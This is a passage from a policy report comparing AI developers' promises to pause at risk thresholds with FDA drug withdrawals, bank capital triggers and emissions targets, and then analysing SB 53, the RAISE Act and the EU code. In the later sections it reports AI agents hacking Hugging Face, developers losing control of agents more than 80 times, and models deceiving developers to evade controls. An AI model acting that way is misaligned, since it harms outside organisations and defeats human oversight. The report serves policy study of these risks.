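McDiarmid's study is good evidence about whether scientists accept a result, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they act on it. The psychologists' promise was unusually easy to keep because they only had to report a new belief. Nobody asked them to withdraw a paper or abandon a research programme. An AI company that accepts an alarming result, as OpenAI did with Astra, still has to decide how much work to stop.

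The difficulty of following through can't be the whole explanation, because most of the women in van Dijk's study kept their preference even when it was for major surgery. They may have kept it because they had already imagined the result in some detail. Women who take a BRCA test often have relatives with cancer, and the link with expected regret suggests that many had thought about how a later diagnosis would feel. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study had also imagined the results, because the study made them consider six possible results. A prospective parent who answers a survey question about Down syndrome may be thinking about it for the first time. But the parents of a child with cystic fibrosis knew the disease intimately, and that didn't make the decision easier and was apparently a reason for some to avoid the test.

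The psychologists' question was also very precise. They gave a probability for a defined effect after a result of a stated size, whereas the couples said that they would "certainly or probably" use a test in a pregnancy that might never happen. Precision probably makes a prediction easier to get right, since the answers before and after the result refer to the same thing. But it may not be enough, because xAI's limit on dishonesty was also precise.

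These studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions matters most. A better test would apply McDiarmid's method to a decision in which people have something to lose, such as a drug maker's decision about what to do after a failed trial. AI developers could run that test on themselves. Before testing a model like Astra, everyone with a say in the decision could record what they would do after each of several possible scores, including one just past the threshold, and give the answers to an outside body. The company would learn in advance whether its leaders agreed about what "halt" meant, and outsiders could later compare each leader's answers with what that leader decided.

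## Drug makers, banks and other institutions with triggers set in advance

When some drug makers get permission to sell a medicine, they agree that they may lose that permission if a later trial fails. Banks accept limits on what they can do if their capital falls, and many large companies have published targets for cutting their emissions. They all have far more money at stake than the psychologists in McDiarmid's study. Regulators may enforce the condition on drug makers and must enforce the limits on banks, but usually nobody enforces a climate target.

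### Cancer drugs that failed their second trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires good evidence that a drug helps patients before a company can sell it. For serious conditions that lack good treatments, it can grant accelerated approval based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as a longer life. The company can then sell the drug but must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial doesn't confirm the benefit, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

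*Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) looked for every cancer use that had received accelerated approval by the end of 2020 and then failed to establish a benefit. It found 18 uses of ten drugs. In 16 cases the confirmatory trial didn't show that patients lived longer, and in the other two the company never completed the trial.

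| What had happened by July 2021 | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew the use | 11 |
| The FDA revoked it over the company's objection | 1 |
| The FDA converted it to a regular approval | 2 |
| It kept its accelerated approval | 4 |

So 12 of the 18 uses came off the label. That is a much better record than the AI developers' one full success in eight, though the two counts measure different things. Withdrawal was slow, taking a median of 1.6 years from the announcement of the bad result, with a range of three months to almost four years. These figures leave out the lung cancer drug gefitinib. The FDA restricted access to it within six months, but its maker took another eight years to withdraw the use formally.

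The FDA usually asked or cajoled companies behind the scenes to make "voluntary" withdrawals because the formal procedure was so onerous, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. Of the ten most recent failures, the makers withdrew four at the FDA's request. The FDA took the other six to a committee of outside advisers in April 2021. The committee voted against two, and the companies withdrew both in July. It voted to keep the other four until another trial was finished, and they stayed. These votes weren't binding, but the companies knew the FDA usually follows them.

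Most of these companies also had less to lose, because all but two of the drugs that lost a use remained on sale for others. This fits the prediction that companies keep promises more often when they lose little by doing so. The fastest withdrawal, of the soft tissue sarcoma drug olaratumab, doesn't fit, because the drug had no other use. Its maker withdrew it within three months. In its trial, the disease had progressed sooner in patients who took the drug, which is harder to dismiss than a lack of benefit.

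The FDA had defensible reasons for leaving some uses approved. For one melanoma drug, it accepted other trials that were positive. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, which criticises a later paper on the subject, argues that survival is often the wrong measure for confirming a benefit. That may be right for some cancers, but survival was a main measure in all 16 completed trials, and a company that has just failed on one measure has an obvious reason to prefer another. The FDA granted bevacizumab regular approval for brain tumours because it delayed the tumour's growth, although it improved neither survival nor quality of life.

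The standard for confirmation may also have become easier to meet. A study covered by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that none of the 28 conversions to regular approval from 2013 to 2020 relied on response rates, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. From 2021 to 2023, seven of 19 did. In such cases, a company can confirm a drug with the same kind of evidence that won its initial approval.

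Delay matters because people keep taking the drugs. *RAPS's Study* reports that while three such drugs were on sale for cancer uses that their makers later withdrew, more than a quarter of patients with those cancers received one instead of standard treatment. Withdrawal doesn't always stop people from taking a drug for that use. Gyawali and colleagues found that an influential set of treatment guidelines still gave one of its two highest grades to eight of the 14 uses they checked, including bevacizumab for breast cancer, for which the FDA had revoked approval.

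Later figures suggest that companies now withdraw more uses, but slowly. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 31 withdrawn cancer uses by August 2025. The 23 that had been approved on trials without a comparison group were withdrawn an average of five years after approval. Another 67 drugs were still awaiting confirmation, 18 of them past the deadline for their trials. Outside cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that only one of 57 uses approved between 1992 and 2018 was withdrawn for lack of proven benefit, more than eleven years after its approval.

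### Makena

Makena was an injection for women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because a trial had found that fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. That trial wasn't designed to show whether their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one, with nearly four times as many women. The second trial found no significant effect on births before 35 weeks or on death and illness among newborns.

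In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing its approval of Makena, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took until August 2021 to grant it. The two sides then spent a year arguing over documents and procedure, and the hearing took place in October 2022. BioPharma Dive noted that December that Makena was still on sale four years after the failed trial. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reported that the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, two and a half years after proposing to.

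During this time, the dispute was over what should happen after the trial failed, not whether it had failed. The outcome was open to argument because the law says only that the FDA "may" withdraw a drug in these circumstances. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) records that Covis, which had bought Makena's previous owner after the request for a hearing, agreed that the trial hadn't confirmed the drug's benefit. The advisers voted 15–0 that it hadn't.

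Covis argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk of premature birth, mostly outside the United States, and was too small to detect an effect in them. Covis had found a group of 87 higher-risk women who seemed to benefit on a new measure, and it proposed selling Makena only to women like these while it ran another trial. It said this trial would be easier to run with the drug on sale. It also warned that withdrawal would leave minority women, who are more likely to give birth prematurely, without a treatment, and would push some patients towards versions mixed by pharmacies under looser manufacturing rules.

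A drug can work in only some patients. Gefitinib, for example, failed its trials in lung cancer patients generally, then won a new approval for those whose tumours have a particular mutation. But Covis chose its group and its measure after seeing the results. If a company tests a useless drug in 20 independent subgroups, with a 5% chance of a false positive in each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one where the drug appears to work. The FDA's drug centre looked for a benefit in several groups and found none. When it tried one of Covis's analyses on the first trial, it didn't get the same result.

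The advisers voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence didn't show Makena to be effective, and 14–1 against leaving it on sale during a new trial. The patient representative undercut one of Covis's arguments by saying that if the drug were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than let a trial assign her at random. Several advisers stressed that nobody had proved Makena useless either, but the lack of proof that it worked was enough to lose the approval, because the burden was on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic took a similar approach when they treated models as dangerous because they couldn't rule out the danger, but they had imposed that burden on themselves and could remove it.

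Covis also stood to lose the whole product, unlike most of the cancer drug makers. It could keep selling Makena while the case continued, so it had a financial reason to delay even if it expected to lose.

### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, too late for Makena, because the new withdrawal procedure didn't apply to cases already under way. AIS Health's *New Law Could Make Accelerated Approval Stricter, If FDA Enforces It* lists the main changes. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on their trials every six months. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. Under that procedure, according to KPMG, the company gets notice, an explanation and a chance to meet the FDA's commissioner or a delegate.

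The power to insist on an early trial is probably the most useful of these. Before approval, a company still needs something from the FDA. Afterwards, it has little reason to hurry towards a result that could end its approval, much as Tarn had little reason to pause once it had benefited from its promise. FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay told a conference covered by RAPS that, under the old rules, trials were supposed to be under way by the time of approval, but if a company met all the other criteria "we couldn't say no".

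There are signs that this part works. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*, most confirmatory trials for the eleven new drugs and biologics given accelerated approval in 2023 were at least under way. The evidence on withdrawals is weaker. Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, called the removal of one cancer drug, Pepaxto, "arduous".

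A larger case is still undecided. Sarepta Therapeutics sells two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The drugs received accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021. In November 2025 the company reported that the drugs' nine-year confirmatory trial had missed its main goal. Patients on the drugs climbed four steps slightly faster than those on placebo, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.309). Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* reports that the chief executive told reporters he didn't see a risk of losing the approvals. The company applied to convert them to full approvals, adding data from patients outside the trial. NeurologyLive (2026) reports that the FDA accepted the applications for review and is due to decide by 28 February 2027. Even if the FDA refuses, the drugs will probably have stayed on sale for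 at least 15 months after the company reported the trial result.

### Banks that run short of capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and repaid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures deposits. Critics blamed US regulators for acting too late in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a system that requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls.

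The thresholds below were in force during the 2008 crisis. The first two ratios compare a bank's capital with its assets weighted by risk, while the leverage ratio uses unweighted assets. Tier 1 capital is the most dependable kind, mainly shareholders' equity.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
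| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | |

A bank that misses any one ratio falls into a lower category. A bank with 9% total capital and 6% Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalised if its leverage ratio is 3.5%. It must carry out a plan to rebuild its capital. Regulators generally have to close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days.

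*Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this worked in the crisis. It found that 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, only slightly lower than the 29.1% for 25 banks that failed without ever reaching a trigger. After adjusting for the banks' condition beforehand, the system may have cut losses by one to three percentage points, but that difference could be due to chance.

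This comparison leaves out some possible benefits of the law. It covers only banks that failed, while another 46 undercapitalised banks closed with little or no loss to the fund. Officials also said that banks held extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and that the 90-day rule helped state regulators close banks despite pressure not to. Still, during the crisis the law mostly failed at its main purpose of preventing losses to the fund.

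The triggers came too late because capital is a lagging indicator. For example, a hypothetical bank with $1 billion in assets and $80 million in capital has a comfortable leverage ratio of 8%. Borrowers stop paying on $120 million of its loans, and the bank will eventually lose half of that. Its ratio stays at 8% until it recognises the loss. Its capital then falls to $20 million and its assets to $940 million, a ratio of 2.1%. This takes it from well capitalised to significantly undercapitalised in one step, close to the level at which regulators must shut it down. Of the 270 real banks that hit a trigger and failed, 40% likewise entered the system below its first level.

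Other measures gave earlier warning. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1.0% at comparable healthy banks. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

Regulators often knew a bank was in trouble before it failed. They had put 82.5% of the failed banks that GAO checked on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. The law allowed them to act on these warnings but didn't require them to. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28% received none until the last 90. Regulators acted sooner in later failures, and those figures fell to 22% and 8%.

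GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers based on signs other than capital, and the regulators generally agreed. But an earlier trigger would also catch more healthy banks, which would then spend money fixing problems they didn't have. In a later report covered by Banking Dive, GAO was still urging the Federal Reserve to act before a bank's finances deteriorate, so the matter doesn't seem settled.

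### Emissions targets that disappeared

Companies set their own climate targets, usually years ahead. Jones (2026) found in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets were at risk.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025, followed up 1,041 firms whose emissions targets were due in 2020. CarbonCopy reported that 9% of the firms missed their targets and 31% had targets that disappeared, which leaves about 60% that apparently met them.

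Among the targets with a known outcome, the success rate was 87% (60 out of 69). If all the targets with no known outcome failed, the true rate was 60%. Some companies may have met their targets without reporting it, but companies usually report good news.

Finnair, Finland's national airline, didn't mention its 2020 climate target in that year's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

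Companies that admitted failure didn't face many consequences either. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, the researchers' summary in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports no significant reaction in share prices or trading, and no significant harm to the failed firms' press coverage or environmental scores. Shareholders didn't bring noticeably more proposals. The researchers suggest that hardly anyone knew about the failures. Journalists mostly relied on what the companies disclosed, so a company that didn't disclose a failure could expect them not to report it. This is consistent with the view that reputation only holds companies to promises that people are watching.

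### How these cases compare with AI development

| | Accelerated approval | Bank capital | Emissions targets | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The drug maker, in a trial the FDA requires | The bank reports its figures and regulators examine it | The company | Mostly the developer |
| Who declares the result | The FDA, often with outside advisers | Regulators, using fixed ratios | The company | The developer |
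| Who can force a response | The FDA, if it chooses to | Regulators, who must act | Usually nobody | Nobody, under the frameworks alone |
| How public a failure is | Usually very public | Public once regulators issue a formal order | Often invisible | Up to the developer, unless someone finds out |

AI frameworks look most like emissions targets, although some governments have begun to change that by law. Drug makers' better record is some evidence that outside judgment and enforcement help. But drug makers are subject to both, and to more publicity, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

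The drug record is probably also too optimistic a guide to AI. A failed trial makes a drug less attractive to doctors, whereas Astra's alarming results came from abilities that made it more valuable. AI also moves much faster. A developer would probably have replaced a model within 1.6 years of a bad result, so withdrawing it then would achieve little. If the model's weights were already public, nobody could withdraw it.

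Bank regulators have two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Every bank reports the same ratios, and hundreds of failures have let researchers check which figures predict trouble. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes to use in setting a threshold. But a good capability test can give a warning before a model has harmed anyone, so it needn't lag as capital ratios do. The warning comes late if the developer is already using the model widely when the results arrive, as OpenAI was in the case where outside testing finished late. Sudden jumps can also surprise AI developers, as they did bank regulators. Most of the failed banks skipped a grade on the regulators' five-point health scale in a single quarter, and OpenAI had about a week's notice of a Critical model, though it had once imagined having six months.

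AI developers are watched much more closely than the 1,041 firms with emissions targets. Only a few developers are at the frontier, and when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, it said so and critics responded at once. But capability thresholds, unlike emissions targets, have no due date, so if a developer quietly drops one, outsiders have no particular day to ask about it. Anyone who remembered Finnair's emissions target could look for the result in 2020 and notice that it was missing.

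## Laws that hold developers to their published plans

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. Before then, no American law specifically required developers to follow their own frameworks. The state can now enforce commitments that were once voluntary, but the law doesn't specify when a developer must pause.

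### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Subject | What a large developer must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it | The developer chooses the content |
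| Revisions | Review the framework yearly, and publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | Nobody has to approve a change |
| Releases | Publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model | It can redact trade secrets and security details |
| Internal use | Send the state a summary of any risk assessments every three months | It can set another reasonable schedule, and the public doesn't see the summaries |
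| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| Whistleblowers | Let certain staff report dangers and violations without reprisal, and give them an anonymous channel | The new protections cover only staff who work on these risks |
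| Penalties | Pay up to $1 million per violation | Only the state's Attorney General can sue |

The ten topics include how the developer sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Conditions for halting development aren't on the list, although METR counts them among the common elements of voluntary frameworks. A developer could therefore satisfy the law with a framework that never mentions halting, but if its framework promises a halt, failing to halt is a violation.

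California's incident-reporting rules didn't cover the first prominent case, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The rules also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

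OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including a wider definition of an incident (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

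The whistleblower rules are narrow too. They protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments had narrowed this group. Other employees can still turn to an older California law, left in place by SB 53, that protects staff who report violations of the law. Since January 2026, an engineer who reveals that her employer skipped a promised test has had a much better claim to protection under that law, because skipping the test may now be a violation rather than just a broken promise.

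The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small, at 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover. If Tarn, the fictional developer, expects to earn $100 million a month from a new model, it will earn back that amount in about seven hours. A court might find several violations, but it would have to find a hundred to match the cost of a one-month delay. Tarn would probably worry more about the lawsuit, the publicity and the documents it would have to hand over.

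### A rule the company can rewrite

When a law requires a company to follow a rule it wrote itself, the company can write a weak rule, or weaken a strong one before it applies. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a developer could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The developer could also discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy".

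The deadline for publishing revisions makes the second problem slightly worse. Suppose that on 1 March Tarn cuts its promised four weeks of outside attacks to one. It releases a model on 20 March and publishes the new framework with a justification on 30 March. Tarn would argue that it met the 30-day deadline and followed the one-week rule, which was in force on the day of release. The Attorney General could reply that a developer must comply with its published framework, so the four-week rule still applied on 20 March. The Attorney General's reading fits the purpose of the law better.

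 The wording of SB 53 doesn't settle the point, though, and Tarn could avoid the argument by publishing the weaker rule on 1 March.

Vague wording gives a company even more protection. xAI's limit on dishonesty was a number, so the Attorney General could prove a breach by comparing two percentages, although xAI released the model in question before the law took effect. Proving that OpenAI had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would take expert witnesses and probably years. A company's lawyers will therefore see precise promises as riskier.

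SB 53 improves on the treatment of emissions targets because a large developer can't lawfully let a material commitment disappear silently, as Finnair's target did. The developer has to publish and explain the change, and a misleading explanation could be a violation. This disclosure helps forecasters even when it doesn't restrain the company. But the developer initially decides which changes are material, and nobody routinely checks whether it follows the commitments it hasn't changed.

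### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation said it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced much of it with California's text. The final act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) doesn't list the ban on unreasonably risky releases among the act's duties.

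New York is stricter about incidents and penalties. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If a developer violates the act, for example by failing to follow its own framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue under the act. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication rules, so New York could tighten some requirements without passing another law.

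The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements.

Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework with its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. It then commits to keep developing, offering or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is closer to a compulsory if-then commitment than anything in SB 53, although the company still sets the criteria and decides whether a model meets them.

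The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and under the act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which is large enough to change a decision like Tarn's if the company expects the Commission to impose it.

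### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU code. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt, is still a separate document and covers practices that can go beyond what the law requires.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
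|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy | Designated framework under SB 53 |
| Highest cybersecurity level | Critical | Tier 3, with nearly the same definition |
| Development at that level | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No promise to halt |
| Safeguards during development | Required at Critical, whatever the release plans | No specific requirement at Tier 3 |
| Release | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Much the same |

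In the document that SB 53 most clearly covers, OpenAI comes closest to promising to halt development when it says it "may" approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader could infer that development shouldn't continue if the risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI doesn't promise that.

The document's scope is another obstacle. Its risk procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI had not released Astra when it said the model might be Critical, so much of the document arguably didn't apply when the promise to halt mattered.

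California might still be able to enforce the older document. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Both documents fit that definition, and OpenAI has written that together they describe its practices. The Attorney General could argue that a company can't escape its duty to comply by giving one set of protocols a different title. OpenAI would presumably answer that it has designated the newer document as its legal framework, and that the older one uses different definitions for different purposes. No court has decided the question.

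The honesty rule offers another way to hold a company to its plan, because it covers the company's statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. OpenAI could violate the rule by advertising a promise to halt that it did not intend to keep. It would be much harder to challenge a promise that OpenAI made sincerely and later interpreted narrowly.

### Enforcement so far

No public action under SB 53 appears to have followed the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Attorney General's office declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation, so there could be an undisclosed one. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

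The Hugging Face incident drew a faster response. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to preserve documents and protect whistleblowers. They also demanded that it stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it showed that it could run those tests safely.

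A letter can't compel a company to stop, and OpenAI was still measuring Astra's ability to exploit software flaws that month. An outside order to stop could also interfere with a safety framework. If OpenAI had stopped all such tests, it would have had no result on Astra to act on.

California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The state sued on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. The complaint alleges that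 about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that OpenAI had told the state of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing.

Those two claims allow remedies that an SB 53 penalty can't provide. California is asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines are modest, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000.

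California also calls OpenAI's promises about safety deceptive. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the reports and safeguards the company had produced since. No court has ruled on the allegations.

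California and Delaware had already obtained safety terms from OpenAI in 2025, when it needed their approval to restructure its business. The two states' attorneys general urged it to "amplify safety" during their review, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, and approved the plan that October. Under the terms, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also require safeguards or halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow.

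That last power is unusual because it doesn't depend on a threshold or on the wording of a framework. But it covers releases, and the promise at issue with Astra was about development. The states obtained these terms while OpenAI still needed something from them. Similarly, the 2022 drug reform lets the FDA require a trial before it approves a drug.

### Suing under older laws

Consumer-protection law can apply to a public promise in any document. The state often has to prove only that a company's statements were likely to mislead, not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under this kind of law in June 2026, and also claimed negligence and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users,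 though, not about thresholds.

This kind of law works best against a company that advertises a safeguard it isn't using. It works poorly when a company openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, because anyone reading the current policy would know the promise no longer applies. It also does little about time inconsistency, since a company can honestly describe its plan today and then openly change it next year.

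Securities law will matter more as developers sell shares to the public. A company that goes public, as Anthropic is preparing to do, can owe investors damages if its offering documents mislead them about something important. US law protects listed companies from liability for many forecasts that carry adequate warnings, but this protection doesn't apply to initial public offerings.

Securities law compensates investors, whose interests may differ from the public's. If a developer breaks a promise to pause and releases a profitable model, its share price may rise. Its shareholders would then have no loss to recover, even if everyone else faced a greater risk. Lawyers worried about shareholder lawsuits will also advise the company to describe its plans as intentions rather than commitments, which makes the plans less useful for predicting what it will do.

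People who suffer harm can sue for damages as well. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes seven product-liability suits alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm. A published framework could help such plaintiffs, because a company that ignored its own precautions will struggle to argue that it was careful.

Someone usually has to be harmed before they can sue for damages, and must then prove that the model caused the harm. A developer would owe nothing if its dangerous model happened to hurt nobody, and might not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. The prospect of damages can make a company more careful in general, but it gives outsiders no clear way to enforce a particular promise to pause.

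### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where that happens. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

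SB 53 still appeared to be in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advised California on how to implement it. The paper described the federal government as still grappling with similar questions. The White House had preferred voluntary standards. In late September, the leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

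A national law could strengthen or weaken the present rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told a conference in February that it would make a good federal standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees. California can amend its law fairly quickly, but Congress might take years to correct a standard that let companies choose their own rules, and in the meantime states might be unable to pass better laws.

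### Whether binding rules discourage ambitious promises

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, it has a reason to promise less. For Tarn, a believable promise to pause was worth 3, and keeping it would subtract an average of 0.5, for a net gain of 2.5. If a vague promise is worth 1 and subtracts nothing, Tarn still prefers the ambitious promise, even if the law would force it to pause. Tarn would prefer the vague promise only if it were worth more than 2.5.

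Now suppose a detailed plan also carries a 30% chance of an accidental breach, perhaps because staff finish a test three days late, and each breach loses Tarn 6 through penalties and legal trouble. This lowers the value of the ambitious promise by 1.8, to 0.7, so Tarn chooses the vague one. In this example, the risk of punishment for honest mistakes deters Tarn, not the pause itself. A law could reduce that risk by letting companies correct minor lapses they report promptly, while keeping heavy penalties for deliberate breaches.

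OpenAI's two frameworks fit the argument, because the company left its most demanding promise out of the one it wrote for regulators. It may only have wanted a shorter document that followed the legal definitions. Anthropic withdrew its pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the law's maximum penalty of $1 million seems too small to explain the decision.

The main reply is that a legislature could require every framework to state when development must stop, who decides, and what result counts as a pass. Tarn could then no longer make a vague promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to set minimum standards. California is considering similar proposals, including having independent third parties write developers' safety plans, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

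Setting minimum content for the plans would require regulators to know which thresholds and safeguards are good enough, and the companies themselves often don't know. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to rules that may turn out to be wrong. New York's experience also suggests that a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk is hard to enact when the governor wants more specific wording.

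A legislature could deal with late revisions without settling any of those technical questions. It could let companies write their own thresholds but require that a weaker rule take effect only 90 days after publication and never apply to a model already in testing. Tarn could still relax its four-week rule in March, but the model it was about to release would have to meet the old rule.

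## Outside review, company structure and agreements between rivals

Developers can make their plans harder to break without new laws. They can let outsiders check whether they follow the plan, give someone other than their managers power over a release, or agree with rivals to stop at the same time. By December 2026 outside reviewers had found a misleading claim in one of Anthropic's risk reports and weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But no reviewer, board or agreement appears to have made either company stop work on a model.

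### Checking whether a company follows its plan

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside firm could check whether a developer does what its framework requires. This is separate from judging whether the framework is adequate, so a company that had promised very little could pass easily.

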